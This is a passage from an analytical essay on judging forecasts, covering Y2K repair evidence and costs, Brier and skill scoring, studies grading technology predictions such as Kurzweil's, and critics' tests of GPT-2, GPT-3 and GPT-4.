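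Repairs had also lowered the count. If engineers had already prevented two-thirds of the critical failures due in 1999, then without any repairs there could have been up to 9 that year and about 17 in 2000. This weakens any argument that the earlier repairs were wasted, but it doesn't affect Quiggin's claim that further repairs were unnecessary. For example, the Global Positioning System's week counter returned to zero smoothly in August 1999. Quiggin counted this in the sceptics' favour, although he agreed that fixing GPS systems had been important.

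| Assumption | Upper limit for 1999 | Upper limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of failures in 1999, the rest in 2000 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 25% in 1999 and 55% in 2000 | 3 | 6.6 in 2000 |
| 35% in 1999, after repairs had prevented two-thirds of that year's failures | 9 without repairs | 16.7 without repairs |
| 5% in 1999, for systems that read only the current date | 3 | 57 |

The argument also assumes that the public would have heard of a critical failure. Companies certainly had Y2K faults that the public didn't know about. The consultancy Cap Gemini surveyed 128 large American companies and found that the share with Y2K problems rose from 7% in December 1997 to 37% in March 1998. By September 1999, 2% of the major firms in one of its surveys reported "business disruptions", according to ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999). Cap Gemini sold Y2K repairs, so it had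 no reason to play the number down. Faults were common, but few interrupted business. That is roughly what Quiggin would have predicted, though there were some disruptions.

### Clocks moved forward

Engineers could test what an unrepaired system would do in 2000 by moving its clock forward. These tests are the most direct evidence available, because they do not depend on comparing Italy with America or 1999 with 2000.

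In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the payroll time clocks stopped working. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility did the same with a reactor's computers, which failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas takes the Swedish story from a secondary website, so it deserves less weight than the Chrysler story, which came from the company's chairman. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County went through thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped.

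People are more likely to repeat stories like these than a report that nothing happened. Kraft's tests of 832 industrial controllers are more useful because the company gave the full count. With 10% of them using dates and 4% of those faulty, the overall rate was

0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, or 0.4%

British government guidance had suggested around 15% for manufacturing, nearly forty times as much.

A rate of 0.4% still matters to a company with many controllers. If faults are independent, a factory with 100 controllers has a 33% chance of at least one fault, since 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33. With 832 controllers, the chance is 96%. This is how hardly any controllers could be faulty even though nearly every big manufacturer had something to fix. Kraft took its few faults seriously because a company whose production line might be undercooking food has to stop the line and destroy the food.

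A fault found in a test would not necessarily have caused a disaster. The Cooperation Center complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. In equipment with embedded processors, a "failure" often meant that managers got wrong information while the machine kept working. Quiggin also pointed out that engineers design critical equipment to stop in a safe state, as when the gates at a level crossing close if the power fails. A reactor that shuts itself down does much the same. The danger would have come from many plants shutting down on the same winter night, and no test of a single plant could measure that risk.

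The clock tests disprove the claim that Y2K was a hoax and support the warning that many systems would fail unless repaired. They are much weaker evidence for the predicted chain of failures, in which one broken system brings down the next.

### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows the total cost to within a factor of two. The table lists the main estimates, most of which appear in the Senate committee's final report.

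| Source of estimate | United States | World | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | $34 billion | not given | Spending in 1999 only |
| Commerce Department | $100 billion | not given | Government and business spending |
| Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion | The Commerce figure, doubled |
| IDC's Project Magellan | $134 billion | $320 billion | The whole effort |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | $300–600 billion | The world figure is a forecast from 1999 |
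| A Newsweek journalist | not given | $500 billion | A global estimate |

Koskinen doubled the Commerce Department's figure because he thought the United States accounted for about half of world spending. Thomas prefers $300–500 billion but admits this range is "not well evidenced". Scientific American gave a figure of more than $250 billion.

The estimates also depend on whether they include new equipment. Many companies replaced old systems that they had planned to replace within two or three years, and Koskinen thought a substantial share of the money went on this. Counting the full price of these systems exaggerates the cost of Y2K. If a company buys a $10 million system two years early and could have earned 7% a year on the money, buying early costs it about $1.3 million, and it gets a better system sooner.

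IDC claimed that Y2K hype had cost the world $70 billion in contingency planning and unnecessary repairs, Barton reports in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. The estimate drew on a survey of 10,000 organisations in 17 countries, statistics for 52 countries and the opinions of IDC's analysts. It amounts to about 22% of IDC's total for worldwide spending, so even this critical estimate implies that more than three-quarters of the spending was reasonable. IDC was hardly neutral, since it was also reminding clients that it had told them not to expect a catastrophe.

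Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, rejected the figure. He said IDC had judged the danger by countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. He and Guenier both compared the critics to someone who complains that they wasted money on fire insurance because the house didn't burn down.

The insurance argument is sound up to a point, since a quiet outcome does not prove that a precaution was foolish, but people can still pay too much for insurance. Guenier himself conceded that "perhaps companies did spend too much", and he noted that insurers could have made a lot of money by covering Y2K, which they had refused to do except on near-impossible conditions.

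There is also direct evidence of waste. Thomas, who thinks the repairs were a great success, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, to make customers buy replacements.

The harm that the repairs avoided is even harder to estimate than their cost. Quiggin found that Australia, which officially spent A$12 billion, accounted for the money in a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. The American government's report was longer but did not compare them either.

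### When to wait for the failure

A simple calculation shows when fix on failure, Quiggin's policy for everything except a few critical systems, is cheaper than repairing in advance. Suppose it costs $500 to check a controller and $1,000 to repair a faulty one, whether before or after it fails. At Kraft's rate of 0.4%, checking in advance is worthwhile only if

0.004 × damage > $500

or, in other words, if one failure would do more than $125,000 of damage. A line full of spoiled food might do that. A bus ticket machine that prints the wrong date would not.

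If a company knows from earlier tests which 10% of its controllers use dates, it can check only those. Since 4% of them will be faulty, the threshold falls to $12,500. Companies that started late could therefore be right to repair equipment that would not have been worth searching for two years earlier.

The calculation is less favourable to waiting if many systems fail together, because programmers become scarce and each repair takes longer. It does not apply to programs that nobody could fix within days. American federal agencies started coordinated repairs in 1995, and some were still working on them in mid-1999.

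Waiting to fix a system until it fails also depends on somebody noticing the failure. The errors in the British pathology system went unnoticed at first because its results looked normal. Quiggin's exception for systems that must run continuously wouldn't necessarily cover a program like that, so he needed another exception for errors that are harmful and hard to see.

The failures that did occur were mostly minor. At the January 2000 conference, managers classed 80% as insignificant, 16% as causing brief interruptions and 4% as causing significant ones. These figures support waiting less than they seem to, because companies had repaired their most important systems first. Without those repairs, the share of significant failures would probably have been higher.

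Few managers had a reason to choose the cheaper policy of waiting. Quiggin argued that anyone who recommended it would gain little if it worked and could face blame or a lawsuit if it didn't, while nobody would sue a company for repairing too much. Koskinen disagreed with him about the spending but described the same incentive. After a major failure, he said, a manager could hardly answer, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." These incentives make some overspending likely but do not show how much there was. Individual companies could also afford to be cautious, since repairs usually cost less than 1% of operating revenue, according to Umpleby.

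### Separate scores for the warning and the spending

Quiggin thought most of the Y2K spending was wasted, but accepted that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems. The Senate committee defended the spending on the basis of the testimony and research available to it in 1998 and early 1999. Thomas called Y2K a "near miss", though he agreed that suppliers, journalists and others had exaggerated the threat.

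Thomas, Quiggin and the committee were judging different things, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Thomas was mainly judging whether the danger was real, and the clock tests support him. Quiggin was mainly judging whether repairing everything was worth the money, and the experience of small firms and unprepared countries supports him for ordinary equipment. The committee judged a decision by what people knew when they made it.

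A warning can be right when the spending is wrong, and the other way round.

| | Repair or testing in advance was worth it | Repair or testing in advance was not worth it |
|---|---|---|
| The system would have failed | A large bank's accounting software | A small firm's invoicing program that its owner could fix in a day |
| The system would not have failed | The first tests of lifts, when nobody knew whether they were at risk | Checks on microwave ovens |

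Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation whose official Y2K advice extended to checking ovens, and he persuaded it to put more of its effort into general emergency planning.

To score the warning, a scorer has to estimate what would have happened without repairs. Suppose an expert said in 1998 that there was a 95% chance of a bank's computers stopping unless somebody repaired them. The bank did repair them, and they kept running. Treating this as an ordinary miss gives a Brier score of 0.9025. But if the scorer thinks, after reading the results of the bank's clock tests, that the unrepaired computers would have had an 80% chance of stopping, the expected score is

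0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.18

If the scorer puts that chance at 10%, the expected score is 0.81. The result depends heavily on this estimate, so the scorer should publish it with the score and keep the forecast separate from those that the outcome settled directly.

Judging the spending requires comparing its cost with the expected loss, using what people knew at the time. The Brier score doesn't make this comparison. A bank that spends $100 million to remove a 20% chance of losing $2 billion avoids an expected loss of $400 million, so the decision is sound even if its programmers find nothing wrong.

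Whether the spending was justified also depends on when it happened. Quiggin thought the evidence for waiting was sufficient in early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. If IDC's two American figures are comparable, about $100 billion of the $134 billion had been spent by the end of 1998. A change of policy in early 1999 could therefore have saved at most about a quarter of the money, and less if critical systems still needed work. Paying engineers to test lifts was sensible in 1997, but by late 1999 the results were public and repeating the tests was a waste of money.

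## Scoring a whole record instead of chosen examples

Collections of famous mistakes usually start from inventions that succeeded. The compiler looks up what people said about the aeroplane or the rocket before it worked, and finds experts who said it never would. Every failure forecast found this way is wrong, because the compiler has left out the inventions that failed.

Suppose inventors propose 1,000 machines, a sceptic says each will fail, and 900 do. The sceptic was right nine times out of ten. But a book about the 100 successes can quote him 100 times, and its readers will think he was always wrong. Hardly anyone will look up his 900 correct forecasts, since few people remember the machines that failed.

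These collections also can't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many forecasts people made in total. Fifty wrong forecasts would be 50% of 100 forecasts but only 1% of 5,000. Even the count of wrong forecasts may be too high, since some famous quotations are misattributed.

Lists of successful predictions have the same defect. Dan Luu, a programmer who checked the records of well-known futurists in 2022, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has an accuracy of 4%, but can list only those 20 and look like a great predictor.

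### Building the record

A scorer can avoid this bias by choosing a source, such as one book or one yearly column, before looking at the outcomes, and then extracting every forecast in it. The source should be the original edition. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to Luu, Ehrlich later changed this to "1970s and 1980s", so a scorer who used the later text would give him an extra ten years.

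This rule is hard to apply consistently. Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself, and the most accurate of those he could score was right 10% of the time. For contrast, he then added people he remembered as good forecasters, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. Luu concluded that detailed knowledge of a subject improves forecasts, but he admits that picking people from memory may have biased the comparison.

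The scorer also has to decide what counts as one forecast. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. That gives a score of 50%, but a grader who treated the whole sentence as one prediction would give it zero. The prediction that came true was also the easy one, because it only said that most roads would stay as they were.

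Splitting one forecast into several can make a record look longer than it is. Someone who predicts faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster software has largely made the same forecast about chips three times, so all three will tend to succeed or fail together.

The graders should work independently, from criteria that the scorer wrote down beforehand, and preferably without knowing whose forecasts they are grading. The scorer can check the wording of a claim by giving a second group the opposite claim. If 60% of one group agree that a device is "common" and 60% of the other agree that it is "not common", the wording is too vague to score.

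### Comparing the record with a simple rule

A hit rate means little until it is compared with what an uninformed person could have achieved. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the public bets he reports, but Luu attributes this mostly to taking the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered. Caplan also had some luck, as when he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after the deadline. Most of his bets were at even odds, so his record does show that he judged better than the people who bet against him. But he rarely bets on a big change, so the record doesn't show that he can foresee one.

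A skill score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than a simple rule, usually the rule of always stating the base rate:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / simple rule's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who only matches the rule gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

Take 100 tasks that no machine can do, and suppose that 90 are still undone when the horizon ends. Someone who gave every task a 90% chance of staying undone has a Brier score of

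0.9 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.09

Someone who said 99% every time has a score of

0.9 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.098

The second forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.098/0.09, or about −0.09. The forecaster was right on 90 of 100 tasks but scored worse than someone who knew only the base rate would have.

To earn a positive skill score, a forecaster has to distinguish the tasks that machines are more likely to manage from the rest. Suppose a third forecaster gives the 20 tasks that seem most likely to be done a 60% chance of staying undone, and gives the other 80 a 97.5% chance. If machines manage 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80, the Brier score is 0.0675 and the skill score is 0.25. All three forecasters have the same hit rate, because they all thought each task was more likely than not to stay undone.

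On a short list, luck can give an overconfident forecaster the better score. A forecaster who always gives a 99% chance of failure scores better than one who always gives 90% if machines manage fewer than 5.5% of the tasks. If each task independently has a 10% chance of being done, the 99% forecaster has a 39% chance of scoring better on a list of 20 tasks, but only about a 6% chance on a list of 100.

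The comparison is also slightly unfair, since nobody knew beforehand that the base rate would be 90%. A scorer can instead use the rate from an earlier period. If 97% of a similar list had stayed undone over the previous period, always saying 97% would have scored 0.095 this time. The forecaster who said 99% would still have negative skill, about −0.03.

### What the systematic studies graded

Researchers grading whole sets of old technology forecasts have mostly looked at predictions that something would arrive. Their results show how often expected inventions failed to appear, but are much weaker evidence of how well people predict failure.

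The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The experts rated widespread business use of computers among the best forecasts and human hibernation for months or years among the worst.

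This rule was demanding. A forecast that seven experts rated "Okay" and one rated "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed. The top rating required a prediction to be remarkable as well as true, so the scale mixed accuracy with boldness. A panel voting only on whether each prediction had come true might have passed more than 45%.

Muehlhauser still thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations separately and said they would take even-money bets on these, "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the innovations on the main list had to be likelier than that. He adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell how surprising the forecasts were at the time.

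All 100 forecasts predicted success, but the results can also be used to score a hypothetical sceptic who gave each innovation a 90% chance of failing to arrive by 2000.

| Forecast for all 100 innovations | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of arriving | 0.45 | −0.82 |
| 90% chance of not arriving | 0.37 | −0.49 |
| 45% chance of arriving (the base rate) | 0.25 | 0 |

The sceptic does better than the enthusiast, but both do worse than someone who said 50% throughout. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. For the computer and communication forecasts, the sceptic's Brier score would have been about 0.65.

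Forecasters do worse over longer horizons. In a study by Fye and colleagues (2013), which Kott and Perconti summarise, about 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the year it named, so longer forecasts had a wider margin in years. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013.

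The published percentages don't separate early arrivals from late ones or from technologies that never arrived, so they don't show that a sceptic would have been right about the other 86% of long-range forecasts. If a technology was predicted for 2010 and arrived in 2005, the forecast counts as a miss, but a sceptic who said "not before 2010" would also have been wrong.

Kott and Perconti's own study reached a more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior U.S. Army scientists made 637 assessments, marking forecasts from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. They describe the overall accuracy as "quite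 high", and it differed significantly between forecasts about information technology and those about physical effects.

Their rules help explain the difference from the other studies. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had demonstrated a qualified system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. This is close to requiring only a first demonstration, which is much easier to meet than widespread use. They also left out vague statements and rewrote hedged ones, so that "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became "will be available". This makes forecasts easier to grade but removes any information about the forecaster's confidence. The study also appeared in 2018, two years before the date of the forecasts, when a grader could confirm that a machine existed but not that one had failed to arrive by 2020.

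Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions made by Americans over those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay as they were did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. This finding is the most direct evidence against the impression, created by lists of famous errors, that people who doubt new technology are usually the ones who are wrong. But predicting that things will stay as they are is not quite the same as predicting that a particular machine will fail, and a difference in accuracy can be real without being statistically significant.

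Wise also found that expertise in the particular subject made no difference to accuracy. That conflicts with Luu's view that the good forecasters had deep knowledge. His finding probably deserves more weight than Luu's because Wise did not select people for having been right, although it concerns a period that ended in 1940.

In another small study, from 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right, but they don't say how the five errors were divided between the two kinds. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

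Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and paid a bounty to people who found grading errors. Luu says the writers did much better than the futurists he had graded, even when he counted the near misses as misses. But he disputes some of the grades. Arb's graders marked as right a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and a claim that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could prove wrong.

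| Study | Forecasts graded | Share judged right | Were failure forecasts scored separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Less than half | Nearly: "no change" was about as accurate as "change" |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | About 45% | No, all were forecasts of success |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | No, all were forecasts of an event |
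| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | "Quite high" | No, all were forecasts of success |
| Mental health study of 1981 | 18 scenarios, nine of them non-events | 72% | Included, but with no separate score reported |
| Arb Research | Predictions by three science fiction writers | Higher than Luu's futurists | No separate score reported |

These studies therefore don't provide a reliable error rate for failure forecasts. The nearest substitute is the share of expected technologies that fail to arrive on time. That share was roughly half for Kahn and Wiener's list and much lower for its computing entries.

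### Grading Ray Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%.

Many people have repeated that figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University in California with Kurzweil. The university charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, so both men had a financial interest in Kurzweil's forecasting record.

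Kurzweil used "essentially correct" partly to mean late. He explained that those 12 predictions were likely to come true within the next year or couple of years, so counting them as successes relied on a new forecast as well as the old one. He also has a $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. He argued that if one passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct. That may be a fair way to judge the vision, but a grader who accepts it is no longer scoring the date.

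He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this essentially correct, partly by counting the several processors inside each device on a desk.

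Kurzweil had one good complaint about his critics, which was that a commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. Those eight are as poor a measure of his overall accuracy as a list of famous errors is of sceptics' accuracy.

Armstrong's check is the fairest because it used the same book and tried to cover every prediction in it. He counted 172 predictions, while Kurzweil had counted 108 and later 147. Nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%.

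The 12-point gap between the two groups shows how much scores depend on the graders when predictions are loosely worded. Volunteers may also have marked some correct predictions as false because they did not know about new products, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 86% and 42%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was far better than chance, but he had no baseline from which to calculate chance.

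Luu arrived at 7%, or 4 correct predictions out of 59, by grading a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. The list drew on more than one book and covered dates from 1985 to 2019. Only about 15 of its entries were for 2009, and about 40 were for 2019, which Kurzweil could not have graded in 2010. The two figures therefore cover different sets of predictions, though they often appear together as if they covered the same set. Luu encouraged that reading in a 2026 essay, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which said the 7% was for the "exact predictions" that Kurzweil supposedly got 86% right.

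The two men also used different rules. Luu graded predictions as written and required every part to be true. One prediction was that computers would range in size from rings and pins to credit cards and books. Kurzweil called it essentially correct, citing small music players and wrist computers. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true. They also disagreed about displays worn over the eyes. Kurzweil said that such displays existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. Luu replied that pilots had used them in 1999, so if a few specialised uses were enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it.

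| Grader | Predictions | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or expected soon | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 from the same book | True or weakly true | 42% of verdicts |
| Armstrong's second group | From the same book | True or weakly true | 30% of verdicts |
| Luu | 59 from a list covering 1985–2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

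Averaging the graders' marks can also change the result. In 2020 Armstrong published a second assessment, of 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made for 2019, and one reader concluded that 12% were true. Luu objected that this was 12% of all the marks, although different volunteers had graded different predictions. He averaged the marks for each prediction instead, and found that only 3 of the 105 (3%) rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false" and the other 70 fell in between. His objection is sound, but his method is harsh, because on a scale where 1 is "true" and 2 is "weakly true", an average below 1.5 requires almost all the graders to agree. The 3% therefore partly reflects disagreement among them.

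The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how Kurzweil did on his predictions for 2009, and the 86% is a worse one. Based on the volunteers' evidence, about 30–40% is more likely.

### A yearly list with published grades

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids several of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss and explains why. The editors never change the original wording, so readers know how many forecasts were made and can dispute any verdict.

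By July 2026 the editors had graded 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, with 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The score was 53% counting only hits, or 59% with half a point for each partial. The 2026 edition then added 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, which lowered the scores to 48% and 57%. Those ten newest predictions score 20% on hits alone but 45% with half credit, so the result depends heavily on which predictions the editors call partial. The editors grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

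The editors reasonably say that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions are of specific and unusual events. But a reader who had bet against all 59 predictions would have won only 20 times, or 28 if every partly correct prediction counted as a win for the reader. This contradicts the editors' claim that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". The bets would have done badly because the editors had chosen events they thought likely. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier or skill score for them.

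Many of the misses were predictions made too early. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The editors graded it a miss a year later, but say it has since come true. They say their worst recent miss was a forecast of failure. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because the robots had not found a market, but investment kept up. They publish separate results by topic, such as 75% for industry and 38% for investment, but not for predictions of failure. The investment figure covers only four forecasts.

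### Rodney Brooks's dated scepticism

Few sceptics have published as orderly a record as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct the AI laboratory at MIT. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and human spaceflight. Some are marked NET, for "no earlier than" a given year, some say that something will happen by a given year, and some say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He promised to review the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, and as the years pass he marks them accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which includes his seventh annual review, from January 2025, he says that he has never changed their wording.

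The dates make his scepticism testable. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2030" fails only if the technology arrives before 2030, so a cautious forecaster could protect his record by choosing distant dates. The predictions that something will happen by a certain year limit this, because they fail if it happens later or never. A scorer should report the two kinds separately.

Brooks also judges his own predictions, and in 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something he expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but in his view the companies have not delivered what they promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. He says that in 2018 people understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no human control after being given a destination. The taxis of 2025 had nobody in the driver's seat, but remote staff sometimes advised the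 car, by his account once every mile or two.

If the promise was to do without human labour, a taxi that needs remote staff has not fully kept it, so the distinction is real. But Brooks introduced the category seven years after making the predictions, and it lets him avoid marking himself wrong. An outside grader could score the predictions twice, leniently by counting any car with an empty driver's seat, and strictly by excluding any car that receives human advice.

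Brooks's case against optimists is less systematic than his own table, because he chose the examples himself. He shows a chart of the dates by which car and technology executives said in 2017 that self-driving cars would arrive, and reports that they missed every date up to the end of 2024. He also recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years. He tells readers to remember such failures when they hear new promises about AI. But optimists have sometimes been right. Kurzweil predicted in his first book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, or by 2000 in Luu's version, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

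Brooks gives no probabilities, so a scorer would have to guess how sure he was before calculating a skill score. He has since added five predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, and some will be harder to grade than the dated ones. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". To make that testable, he would have to name a task and a success rate, for example by predicting that no humanoid robot on sale by then will button a shirt as quickly and reliably as an adult.

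## Scored forecasts that language models would fail

Forecasts that language models would fail could usually be checked within a few years, and sometimes within months. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Critics tested each model and published its mistakes, so there is plenty of original text to examine, but much of it is hard to score because the critics mostly described the current model and left readers to infer what they expected of the next one.

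### What would count as success

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt (the text a user gives it) can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A critic and an admirer can both post genuine examples from the same model. The score for a forecast of failure therefore depends heavily on whether a single success is enough to refute it or the model must succeed reliably.

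The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model fails. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, gave GPT-2 the opening "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and it continued with "Spanish". He counted this as a mistake, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed, arguing that the model imitates what people write and that native English speakers hardly ever tell each other they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask about the person's first language, a later version of GPT-3 answered correctly. Predicting that a model will fail Marcus's prompt is therefore different from claiming that it lacks information about what language people in Trenton speak.

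A scorer also needs to know whether the claim covers a model working alone or one that can use a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs its code. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed hybrid systems that combine learning with built-in knowledge and reasoning. Two years later, Marcus's *What does it mean when an AI fails?* limited its criticism to language models "on their own" and exempted hybrids. If a model solves a problem by writing and running a program, the result refutes the forecast "AI will fail at this" but may support Marcus's view that the language model needed help.

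Publishing a test can spoil it, because developers train models on text from the web. An example that a critic posts this year may be in next year's training data. The usual check is to change the names, numbers and setting and see whether the model still succeeds.

Finally, the claim may concern one model, a method, or all later models. A statement that GPT-3 can't do something describes the present, as Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess did. Claims about a method are the hardest to judge, because the scorer has to know how developers built the later models. Marcus complained that OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training data, which left outsiders unable to explain its successes or predict its failures.

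### Marcus's examples against GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus published examples of GPT-2's errors in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient in January 2020. He told the model that he had put two trophies on a table and added another, and it gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. He treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a machine could learn to understand language from data alone, with almost nothing built in, and concluded that "so far it has failed".

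Those words are a judgment of the technology as it was in 2020. The article ends with advice to consider investing in other approaches. It gives no deadline or probability, so it can't receive a Brier score, though many readers reasonably took it to mean that larger models of the same kind would keep making the same mistakes.

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a similar critique of GPT-3, titled *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one of their prompts, somebody with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They published all 157 of their tests, of which GPT-3 passed 71 (45%). They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped the ones that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so the success rate does not show how often GPT-3 failed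 in ordinary use, and they did not claim that it did.

Several people have since repeated the tests on newer models.

| Tester | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Marcus | GPT-3 in 2020 | 157 tests of about 80 examples | 45% right |
| Astral Codex Ten | GPT-3 in 2022 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right |
| Astral Codex Ten | GPT-3 in 2022 | 6 that the 2020 version had failed | 4.5 right |
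| Davis and Marcus | GPT-3 in 2022 | 80 of the 2020 examples | 50% right |
| *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* | GPT-4 in 2023 | The same 9 and 6 | 15 right |

Alexander found that GPT-3 had improved greatly by 2022, while Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, found a rise of five points, small enough to be chance. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts the old version got wrong, so his test could not detect decline. GPT-3 did get worse on some prompts, including one that asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, less two, plus three. Its answer was seven in 2020, which is correct, and five in 2022.

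This kind of selection can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each prompt right. If someone retries only the prompts it failed, it will get about half of them right, and it will get at least four out of six right about 34% of the time. Alexander's six prompts are therefore weak evidence. GPT-4's result is much stronger evidence, because a model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right only once in about 33,000 attempts.

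Some readers of the GPT-4 test suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's questions. One reader replied that the web pages containing those questions mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would not have helped. Another reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This was a small check, but leaked answers probably don't explain most of the improvement.

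### What Marcus forecast about GPT-4

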